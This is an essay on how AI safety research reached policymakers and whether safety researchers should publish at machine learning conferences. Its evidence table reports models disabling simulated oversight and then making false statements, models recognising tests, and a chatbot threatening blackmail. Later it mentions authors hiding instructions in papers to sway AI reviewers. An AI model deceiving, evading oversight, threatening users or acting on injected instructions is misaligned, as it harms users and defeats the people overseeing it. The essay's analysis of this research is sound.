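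In its own response, Bostrom's institute at Oxford offered the government four "shovel ready" topics, including reward hacking and scalable oversight, with a recent paper for each. Critch's response for MIRI urged that machine learning researchers learn to look for ways their systems could fail, as security engineers do.

In January 2017 a second group of advisers, a secretive panel of scientists called JASON, reported to the Department of Defense. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, JASON dismissed claims that AI posed an existential threat as "at best uninformed", and attached little military importance to AI that could act like a human. The Federation of American Scientists notes that JASON did consider systems that perform particular tasks very important to the department, and distinguished them from such general AI. JASON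 said most computer scientists also dismissed the existential threat, and thought the fears had little to do with the field's fastest-moving research.

The plan and the JASON study conflict less than they seem to. A research agenda can easily include a remote possibility, while JASON had to say what mattered to the military. Both are compatible with a government that funds some safety research and otherwise ignores the worry. They also came too early to show what a large body of conference papers might do, since Krakovna had found only two main-conference papers on long-term safety at NIPS in 2016. They do show that safety research could get into a federal plan without many such papers, and that a few papers had not changed the advice officials received about catastrophe.

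### The International AI Safety Report

The best place to look for the influence of papers today is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers the most capable general-purpose systems and has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The second edition makes no policy recommendations, but it devotes a section to the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems with no clear way of regaining it, an idea JASON had treated as ignorance nine years earlier.

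The first hundred references give a rough idea of what such a document relies on. Fifty are preprints, 23 are papers from journals or conference proceedings, 19 are company documents, and the other eight include a textbook and reports by research organisations. Only eight of the hundred come from NeurIPS or ICML, including the paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind most current language models) and two papers on training models from human preferences, which build on the 2017 NIPS paper. The writers mark sources from AI companies with an asterisk, and 45 of the hundred have one.

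These references come from the chapter on how the systems work, where company documents are often the only source, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. The count also overstates the amount of unreviewed work, because Bengio and colleagues cite well-known papers on translation and image recognition as preprints, although ICLR accepted both. They apparently saw no need to point officials to the reviewed versions.

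The section on losing control draws on several kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Company reports | Anthropic and OpenAI describe new models that can sometimes tell when they are being evaluated |
| Government evaluation | In British tests, models were good at obtaining computing power but less consistent at other steps towards copying themselves |
| Laboratory experiment | Models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight, then made false statements about it |
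| Conference paper | An agent learned to collect a coin that was always in one place, and still went there after researchers moved the coin |
| Incident | An early version of a leading chatbot threatened to blackmail and expose a user |

The paper on the coin experiment is the kind that advocates of mainstream publication had hoped for. ICML published it in 2022, with David Krueger as a co-author, and four years later it was being used to explain to governments how a system can acquire the wrong goal. But the reports of models recognising tests and disabling oversight are more worrying, because they concern language models that people were using. Companies and testing organisations produced much of that evidence, and could publish it without waiting for a conference.

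Speed matters to governments. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they issued an interim update in 2025 because their annual report could not keep up. A conference takes months to review a paper, and by then a company may have replaced the model the paper describes.

Officials still need somebody to check the evidence, and Bengio and colleagues have their own review process. Outside specialists read early drafts. Bengio and colleagues then collect comments on the whole text from a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior scientists, and representatives of companies and civil society. The first mechanism therefore operates, but through a committee that assesses the evidence as a whole. Acceptance at NeurIPS is at most one reason for the committee to trust a result,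 though it may have counted for more in choosing the committee's academic members.

Using evidence published before December 2025, the committee judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, although the relevant abilities were improving. For risks from future systems, it relied on modelling, controlled experiments and theoretical analysis. The committee treated the subject with considerably more respect than JASON had, though much of the uncertainty remained.

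### Laws, plans and the fear of acting early

Laws rarely cite research papers, so the influence of research on them is harder to trace. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art". Expert groups, one of them chaired by Bengio, had already drafted a code of practice to explain how companies could comply. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, and its stated justification refers to a group of experts the governor had convened. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models directly and supplied the British results in the table above.

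The federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, on the grounds that the military can't safely rely on systems whose outputs nobody can explain. This is the most favourable case for Critch, because officials wanted techniques that safety researchers had already begun to develop, and had a reason to want them that didn't involve extinction.

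The European wording also fits his account, because a company's legal duty grows stricter as evaluation methods improve. Voluntary practice also came before much of the law. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025, and report that a few jurisdictions were starting to make such practices legal requirements. But publishing a plan and reporting an incident are the sort of paperwork that Holtman said needed no new science. None of these measures sets a numerical limit on the probability that a model will escape control, and Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to tell at what point mitigation should become mandatory. Critch's mechanism predicts this gap when the technique is missing, although legislators' reluctance would produce the same gap.

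Many people who worried about an AI catastrophe had not wanted regulation too soon. Karnofsky had warned in 2016 that alarming publicity could lead to premature regulation and make researchers hostile. The Future of Life Institute said at the time that the best course was to support safety research, not to impede the technology. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, quoted that statement in his response to the White House that year, while urging officials not to talk about AI in alarming terms.

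Events in California later gave some support to the fear that an early attempt at regulation would provoke hostility. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored a bill that Andrew Ng and other prominent researchers opposed, and the governor vetoed it. He then convened the experts whose work led to a milder law in 2025. The failed bill did not prevent the later law and may have hastened it.

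Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Years of discreet technical papers produced a research plan but very little policy. Governments commissioned a thorough review of the evidence only after ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023, which suggests that alarm got their attention and the research then gave them material to review.

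### A community with its own institutions

Officials who rely on experts also need to know how they became experts. In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, Shazeda Ahmed (2023) argued that AI safety owed much of its influence to a small, well-funded set of communities. She and her colleagues at Princeton began tracking the field in spring 2022 by looking at what its funders paid for. They found online forums where newcomers encountered the ideas, a careers service that steered them into jobs, professional forecasters, a research programme, and prize competitions worth up to $1 million. Organisers increasingly held these competitions at computer science conferences, as the NeurIPS workshop did in 2022. Ahmed saw this as part of an effort to bring AI safety into mainstream computer science.

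The same community may also have trained the authors and offered the prizes, which adds to the problem of papers sharing a funder. Ahmed accepts that many newcomers don't share the founders' philosophy, but says they must still pass through institutions the founders shaped. She fears an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other views. Her example is the American executive order of October 2023, which used wartime production powers to oversee the largest models but was vaguer about discrimination and other known harms.

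The usual answer is that where a claim comes from doesn't determine whether it is true. If a safety organisation reports that a model disabled its oversight, a sceptical laboratory can run the test again. Ahmed's essay examines the community's history and money but does not dispute any particular finding. It also describes the feared catastrophe as hundreds of years away, whereas Karnofsky's case for funding the work rested on a chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

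This answer works well for experiments and less well for forecasts. Nobody can rerun a future loss of control, so officials have to trust the judgment of the people who study it. Ahmed's criticism is therefore strongest where Bengio and colleagues had to depend on modelling and theory.

The same objection applies to the choice of subject. The first edition of the international report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The second left these out to focus on emerging risks, partly because a United Nations panel was to consider AI's broader effects. An official who reads only the second edition will learn a lot about loss of control but little about discrimination in hiring.

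However, the people involved are more varied than the term "monoculture" suggests. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition included the economist Daron Acemoglu; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI; and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Ahmed cites Nelson as noting that the government had opened AI regulation to public debate. One reader of Ahmed's essay expected the newcomers to outnumber the old guard soon, since computer security specialists and even the British prime minister were taking an interest.

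## What publishing in these venues cost, and when it was worth it

Turning safety research into a conference paper can take weeks or months that the researcher could have spent on the next problem. People who advocated publishing for credibility seldom took this time into account between 2015 and 2020. Safety researchers argued about it at length in 2023, after David Krueger, then at Cambridge, complained on the forum LessWrong that too many of them weren't trying to publish at conferences.

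### The argument over Krueger's complaint

Safety researchers outside universities and the big AI companies told Krueger, as Transformer later recounted, that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. They also said that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, were too busy, and had nobody who wanted to do it. Krueger answered that they were missing people they had never met, some of whom might have valuable expertise, and that they could learn to write papers or hire someone to help. He concluded that funders might have to require grantees to produce work that outsiders can follow.

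Krueger also made what he called a cynical suggestion, that not publishing creates a "moat" because newcomers have to talk to the researchers already in the area, and nobody more skilled turns up to show that those researchers' work is wrong. Other readers found this far-fetched, since anyone can open a forum post, and thought that researchers avoided writing papers because it is slow and boring. Krueger replied that he was describing incentives and wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives.

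Several readers with academic backgrounds backed his main point. One had shown forum articles to people in machine learning, who said they had never heard of the author or couldn't tell what the article meant without code or mathematics. Another, who worked in mainstream machine learning, disliked how academics write to impress reviewers but often found LessWrong even harder to understand. These are anecdotes, but they describe a real loss, because researchers who can't understand a post can't correct it or build on it.

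Steven Byrnes, whose alignment research draws on neuroscience, gave the fullest reply. He distinguished between figuring things out, explaining them to people who already work on catastrophic risk, and explaining them to the rest of machine learning. He agreed that the third was worth doing, but thought that for some projects, getting the results into a conference would reduce progress on the first two by half or more. The loss would be larger if aiming for a conference changed what the researcher chose to study. He compared safety researchers to climate modellers, who should spend most of their time building better models with other modellers, in their own jargon, while other people write the popular books.

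Byrnes also doubted that conferences were the best way to reach outsiders. Most conference papers get little attention, and he thought a blog post in ordinary machine learning vocabulary would be about as likely to be read, for far less work. Anyone who wanted a citable document could post a preprint. In two years of full-time work he had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment, yet he was confident that many more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent that time on journal articles.

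David Manheim, who writes for both academic outlets and the forums, replied that Byrnes was unusually good at approaching people. Most researchers are not, and those early in their careers have trouble getting people to listen without a publication record. Manheim also thought that researchers who weigh only what they themselves gain and lose will publish too little, because the author does the writing and formatting while most of the benefit goes to other people, who can use the result or find mistakes in it.

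This is a good argument about researchers who are looking after their careers, but it is weaker for those who already choose their work by how much it reduces the risk, because the research they would give up to write the paper would also have benefited everybody. Byrnes added that researchers tend to get jobs and status for visible signs of progress more than for progress itself, so academics have a reason to publish too much. Both arguments could be right about different people. A professor is paid partly to publish, while a researcher whose funder reads LessWrong gains little from an acceptance at ICML.

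They disagreed less about preprints. Manheim said researchers should start with them because preprints bring many of the benefits without the burden of review, although they attract less feedback. But the two pieces of forum research that Manheim had helped turn into preprints both needed substantial rewriting and expansion.

### When the work gained exceeds the work lost

The dispute is easier to settle for a particular project if both sides of it are in the same unit, weeks of the author's own research. Publishing pays when

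*n* × *w* × *q* > *h*

Here *n* is the number of additional researchers the publication draws to the problem, *w* is the number of weeks each spends on it, *q* is the value of one of their weeks relative to one of the author's, and *h* is the number of weeks the author gives up. Krueger and Byrnes disagreed about every term except perhaps *w*. Krueger thought that outsiders could bring expertise the author lacks, which would make *q* high, possibly above 1. Byrnes thought that a conference adds little to *n* and that *h* can be very large.

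Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an author would need ten weeks to turn a finished forum post into an accepted conference paper. The paper would draw in two researchers for 20 weeks each. They drift towards easier versions of the problem, so a week of their work is worth a quarter of a week of the author's. The gain is 2 × 20 × 0.25, or ten weeks of the author's work, which equals the time spent on publishing.

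But the author could stop at a preprint. Suppose the preprint takes four of the ten weeks and would bring in 1.5 researchers on average. Conference acceptance would then bring in only 0.5 more on average.

| Step | Author's weeks given up | Researchers drawn in | Gain in author's weeks | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From forum post to preprint | 4 | 1.5 | 7.5 | +3.5 |
| From preprint to conference paper | 6 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 |
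| Both steps | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

In this example, the preprint is clearly worth writing but the conference submission is not, although the two look neutral when assessed together. The result depends on how many people take up the problem only because the paper was accepted. The estimate here is 0.5, and it would have to be 1.2 to justify the last six weeks of work.

The time lost to publishing varies just as widely between authors. If conferences halve a researcher's useful output for a year, as Byrnes feared for some projects, the researcher loses 26 weeks of work, and the papers must draw in more than five people to make up for it. A doctoral student whose experiments already suit NeurIPS might lose two weeks, and would break even if two in every five such papers each brought in one person. The student also needs the publication to get a job. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences"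 was therefore a reasonable submission to NIPS in 2017, and it was equally reasonable for somebody working on the foundations of decision theory to stay away.

Nobody seems to have measured *n* for safety papers, and the career surveys missed most of the academics who might have come to AI safety through such a paper.

Review can also help the author directly. Manheim warned that people can easily mistake forum work for progress when a reviewer would quickly show that it repeats earlier research or isn't fully thought out. In the example above, a review that saved the author 3.5 weeks of work on a mistaken idea would make the conference submission worthwhile even if it drew in nobody else. It is unclear how often reviews are this useful. In the discussion of an earlier proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, a commenter with several peer-reviewed physics papers said the only useful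 feedback any reviewer had provided was about a typo.

### How much an acceptance tells a reader

An acceptance will attract extra readers only if they think it means something. NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent its decisions are by giving the same submissions to two independent committees. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the 2014 experiment, which they had run as the conference's programme chairs. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023) reports a repeat in 2021 with about five times as many papers.

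| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if both chose at random | about 36% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

Reviewing was about as inconsistent in 2021 as in 2014, even though the field grew enormously between the two experiments. In both years, a different committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

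Acceptance is not purely a lottery, though people often quote that last figure as proof that it is. In 2014, a paper had a 51 per cent chance of acceptance by the second committee if the first had accepted it, and an 18 per cent chance if the first had rejected it. That nearly threefold difference makes acceptance useful to somebody with no other way to judge a paper, but it is still a weak basis for trusting any single one.

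Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to the reviewers' individual tastes. They divided each score into a part shared by all of the paper's reviewers, a part that reflected how generous the reviewer was in general, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. After they removed the effect of generosity, the shared part and the remainder each accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

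Cortes and Lawrence also checked the papers' citations seven years later. Higher review scores did not go with more citations among the 414 accepted papers they analysed, but they did among rejected papers. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting weak papers and poor at picking out the best ones. Citations are a crude measure of value, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledged, and acceptance itself may affect them. But most outsiders, such as officials and donors, mainly need peer review to help them avoid relying on bad work, and reviewers seem to offer some protection against that.

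Inconsistent reviewing may even have helped safety papers. Cortes and Lawrence pointed out that two committees could agree perfectly by judging papers on their number of references, and that when reviewers make mistakes, variation stops them from always making the same mistake about the same type of paper. A perfectly consistent committee would rarely accept papers on a topic that most reviewers disliked. Because reviewers at NeurIPS varied so much, an author could resubmit and hope for more sympathetic ones.

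Submitting again takes time, though. Reviewing for NeurIPS 2021 took four months, from 28 May to 28 September, and the conference was in December. An author with a 50% chance of acceptance at each attempt has a 25% chance of being rejected twice in a row. At that speed, two rejections take eight months and leave the author with no accepted paper to show a hiring committee. Meanwhile, the author has to answer reviewers and often run the extra experiments they ask for.

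### Delays of months and delays of years

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in any other field. That delay is a strong reason not to wait for a conference before releasing a finding about a current model, but a much weaker reason not to submit the paper, because the author can post a preprint the same day. Adam Gleave said that by the time the big papers reach a conference, people have usually seen them on Twitter.

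The venue's endorsement arrives months late. The delay barely affects researchers who can judge the work themselves, but people who need the endorsement, such as officials and donors, have to wait or act without it. This is a problem for the credibility rationale, because those are the people the papers were supposed to persuade.

The longer delay is in training people. Suppose a student who reads a safety paper needs three years to become useful. That recruit contributes for seven years if the decisive period for AI ends ten years after the paper appears, but for only one year if it ends after four. Publishing takes the author the same number of weeks either way, so the sooner advanced AI arrives, the harder it is to justify publishing to recruit students. Short timelines reduce the value of a paper less if it attracts experienced researchers, who can switch topics within months.

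Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect AGI within two years may feel that they "can't be standing around writing". A commenter on Krueger's post drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. As the commenter remembered it, the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and that time had come because there was none left to wait. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because somebody with two years left should stop writing papers meant to inspire students but explain finished results sooner to whoever can use them.

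By this reckoning, the papers of 2016 and 2017 came at a good time. A student who took up the subject then could have done nearly a decade of work by now, and the field was so small that one more person made a noticeable difference. The early papers could also do the most for the subject's reputation, because there were so few others. In 2026, ICLR and ICML together accepted 999 safety papers, so one more will do almost nothing to show that safety research is respectable. A researcher deciding whether to submit a paper now has to justify the time by what readers and reviewers will do with that particular result.

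The time it takes to write a paper is changing too. In its plans for AI tools, the Alignment Journal, a new publication for alignment research, expects changes in how people write and read to alter the form of papers and the role of reviewers. If a language model can turn a rough post into a clear draft in an afternoon, researchers have much less reason to complain that nobody has time to write papers. They would still face the delay and the pressure to choose topics that reviewers will like.

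### Topics that conferences favour

That pressure could do more harm than all the weeks of formatting, because it affects which research gets done. The main conferences have accepted hundreds of safety papers on interpretability and on training or attacking models, but only 34 on scheming and nine on control. Conceptual work rarely offers the measurable improvement that reviewers look for.

The low numbers have at least two possible explanations. Researchers may have dropped these subjects because they would be hard to publish, so the research was never done. Or they may have done the research and sent it somewhere else, where fewer outsiders see it. The first is much worse for safety, while the second mainly weakens the credibility argument.

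There is good evidence that some authors sent their work outside these venues. Jan Kulveit, a safety researcher, estimated in *You should go to ML conferences* (2024) that mainstream machine learning trails the safety community by one to five years on conceptual questions and keeps rediscovering topics that safety forums already covered. The forums could be ahead only if people had kept working on subjects the conferences neglected. The later papers almost never cite the forum discussions, and Kulveit suspected this was partly because their authors don't know the discussions exist.

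Evidence that authors dropped topics is harder to find, because the papers they decided not to write don't appear in the published record. In 2013 Yudkowsky conceded that MIRI valued the Löbian obstacle partly because people could work on it, and ten years later Byrnes worried that conferences would influence researchers' choices in a similar way. To find out how common this is, someone would have to compare each researcher's informal posts with their submissions and ask what they gave up, but no such study seems to exist.

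Companies can also filter research before conference reviewers see it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". A former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Neither source was named, and both were talking about one company. But they describe researchers avoiding topics before writing anything, an effect that is hard to see in the conference figures.

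### What researchers lost by building their own outlets

Some founders of the safety community's institutions chose to do without conferences. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, opened in 2018. Its creators wrote in the announcement, quoted in the EA Forum wiki, that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could provide "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

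Posting on the forums is certainly faster, and Transformer credits both with detailed, good-faith discussions that traditional venues rarely host. Transformer also describes how bad conference reviewing has become. Reviewing is compulsory, difficult and unpaid, and so many reviewers were handing the job to ChatGPT that ICML added a statement condemning the practice. ICML also had to forbid authors from hiding instructions in their papers to make the chatbot write a favourable review.

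According to Transformer, researchers nevertheless lost something valuable by leaving, namely readers with different assumptions and the public trust that academic science has built up. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a model, ignored mainstream venues and so reinvented existing methods. A comparison of the forums with mainstream venues should count time spent on reinvention as well as time spent formatting papers, but advocates of the forums tend to leave reinvention out.

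The lack of sceptical readers may be more serious for research on scheming. A team quoted in Transformer compared this work to attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language, in which researchers who wanted to find language read too much into what the animals did. The team wrote that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already believe that very powerful AI could arrive soon. Reviewers without that belief would be more likely to ask whether a model was plotting or merely following a badly worded prompt. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of this research, so the criticism comes from fairly close to the community.

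Conference review would only partly solve the problem of researchers reinventing older work. Interpretability is already the largest safety topic at the main conferences, yet complaints about reinvention have continued. Three hurried reviewers may not know the older literature either.

As an easier remedy, Kulveit suggested attending conferences without necessarily submitting anything. About a third of that year's best-paper awards at ICML went to papers relevant to safety, and Kulveit guessed that conferences offered two to three times as much practical safety research as LessWrong and similar channels. Posters were the most efficient way to find it. Kulveit would read all the titles in a session, cutting perhaps 600 papers to 60, then read the abstracts and question the researchers presenting the dozen or so that were left. A short conversation often revealed an assumption or failed experiment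 that the paper did not mention.

Attending a conference for a few days takes far less time than the weeks needed to publish there, and would bring in much of the outside knowledge that Krueger thought the forums lacked. It would do little to spread the forums' ideas to outsiders. For that, Kulveit favoured turning some forum posts into conference papers, especially posts that explain why a safety method people are likely to try will not work. These posts also do well on the break-even test, since one clear warning could save many outsiders from wasting their time.

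Safety organisations also hold their own meetings. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, brought together nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety groups in July 2026. Researchers can discuss their work at such a meeting without going through peer review, but the people who attend already think alignment is worth a day of their time. The meeting doesn't reach machine learning researchers who would only come across a safety poster by chance at a mainstream conference.

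### A journal for alignment

In an attempt to combine the two systems, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that their new peer-reviewed journal, *The Alignment Journal*, was open for submissions. Its scope is close to the reverse of what machine learning conferences reward. The editors want claims that would still matter if every particular model, dataset and benchmark were deleted, such as a theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". They will normally reject, without sending to reviewers, new benchmarks, evaluations without a theoretical advance, and training methods whose main merit is a better score.

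The Alignment Journal also tries to fix the faults that drove people away from peer review. In April, it announced plans to pay reviewers, with more money for careful and prompt work. Under one suggested scale, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent review that arrived two weeks early would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the public summary. The organisers considered about $3,000 a paper reasonable, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

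A conference reduces several experts' opinions to a yes or no, and the NeurIPS experiments showed that a different committee might well have reversed the decision. The journal's public summary addresses this weakness. For each accepted paper, the journal will publish a reviewer's account of its strengths, flaws and likely audience, so readers can see why the reviewers liked it and how far to trust it. Authors must also post a preprint, so nobody has to wait for the reviewers before reading the work.

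The journal could greatly reduce *h* for a theorist who would otherwise have to change a project to suit ICML. Whether it can raise *n* is less clear. One of its aims is to make the best alignment research understandable to neighbouring fields and funders, but it is too new to have a reputation that would add to a paper's credibility, and its money comes mainly from funds that already support AI safety. Acceptance at NeurIPS impresses sceptics partly because the reviewers had no stake in the subject.

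The organisers seem aware of this. They plan to recruit reviewers from other disciplines, and their advisers include the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in 2026 and also works on safety at OpenAI. Several people who wrote the early conference papers have also joined. Hadfield-Menell is a senior editor, alongside Kulveit, and Christiano and Krakovna are advisers. Their names may help attract good submissions, though they will reassure mathematicians and machine learning researchers more than people who distrust the safety community.

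The first submissions to the Alignment Journal support the idea that authors had been sending neglected topics elsewhere. In October 2026, the journal's home page listed four papers under review. One was a proof about when a panel of AI reviewers, none of them fully trustworthy, can safely approve another system's actions. Another analysed when a system that has learned an imperfect version of human values would cause a catastrophe, which is close to the fear Bostrom wrote about in 2014. All four still needed at least one reviewer.
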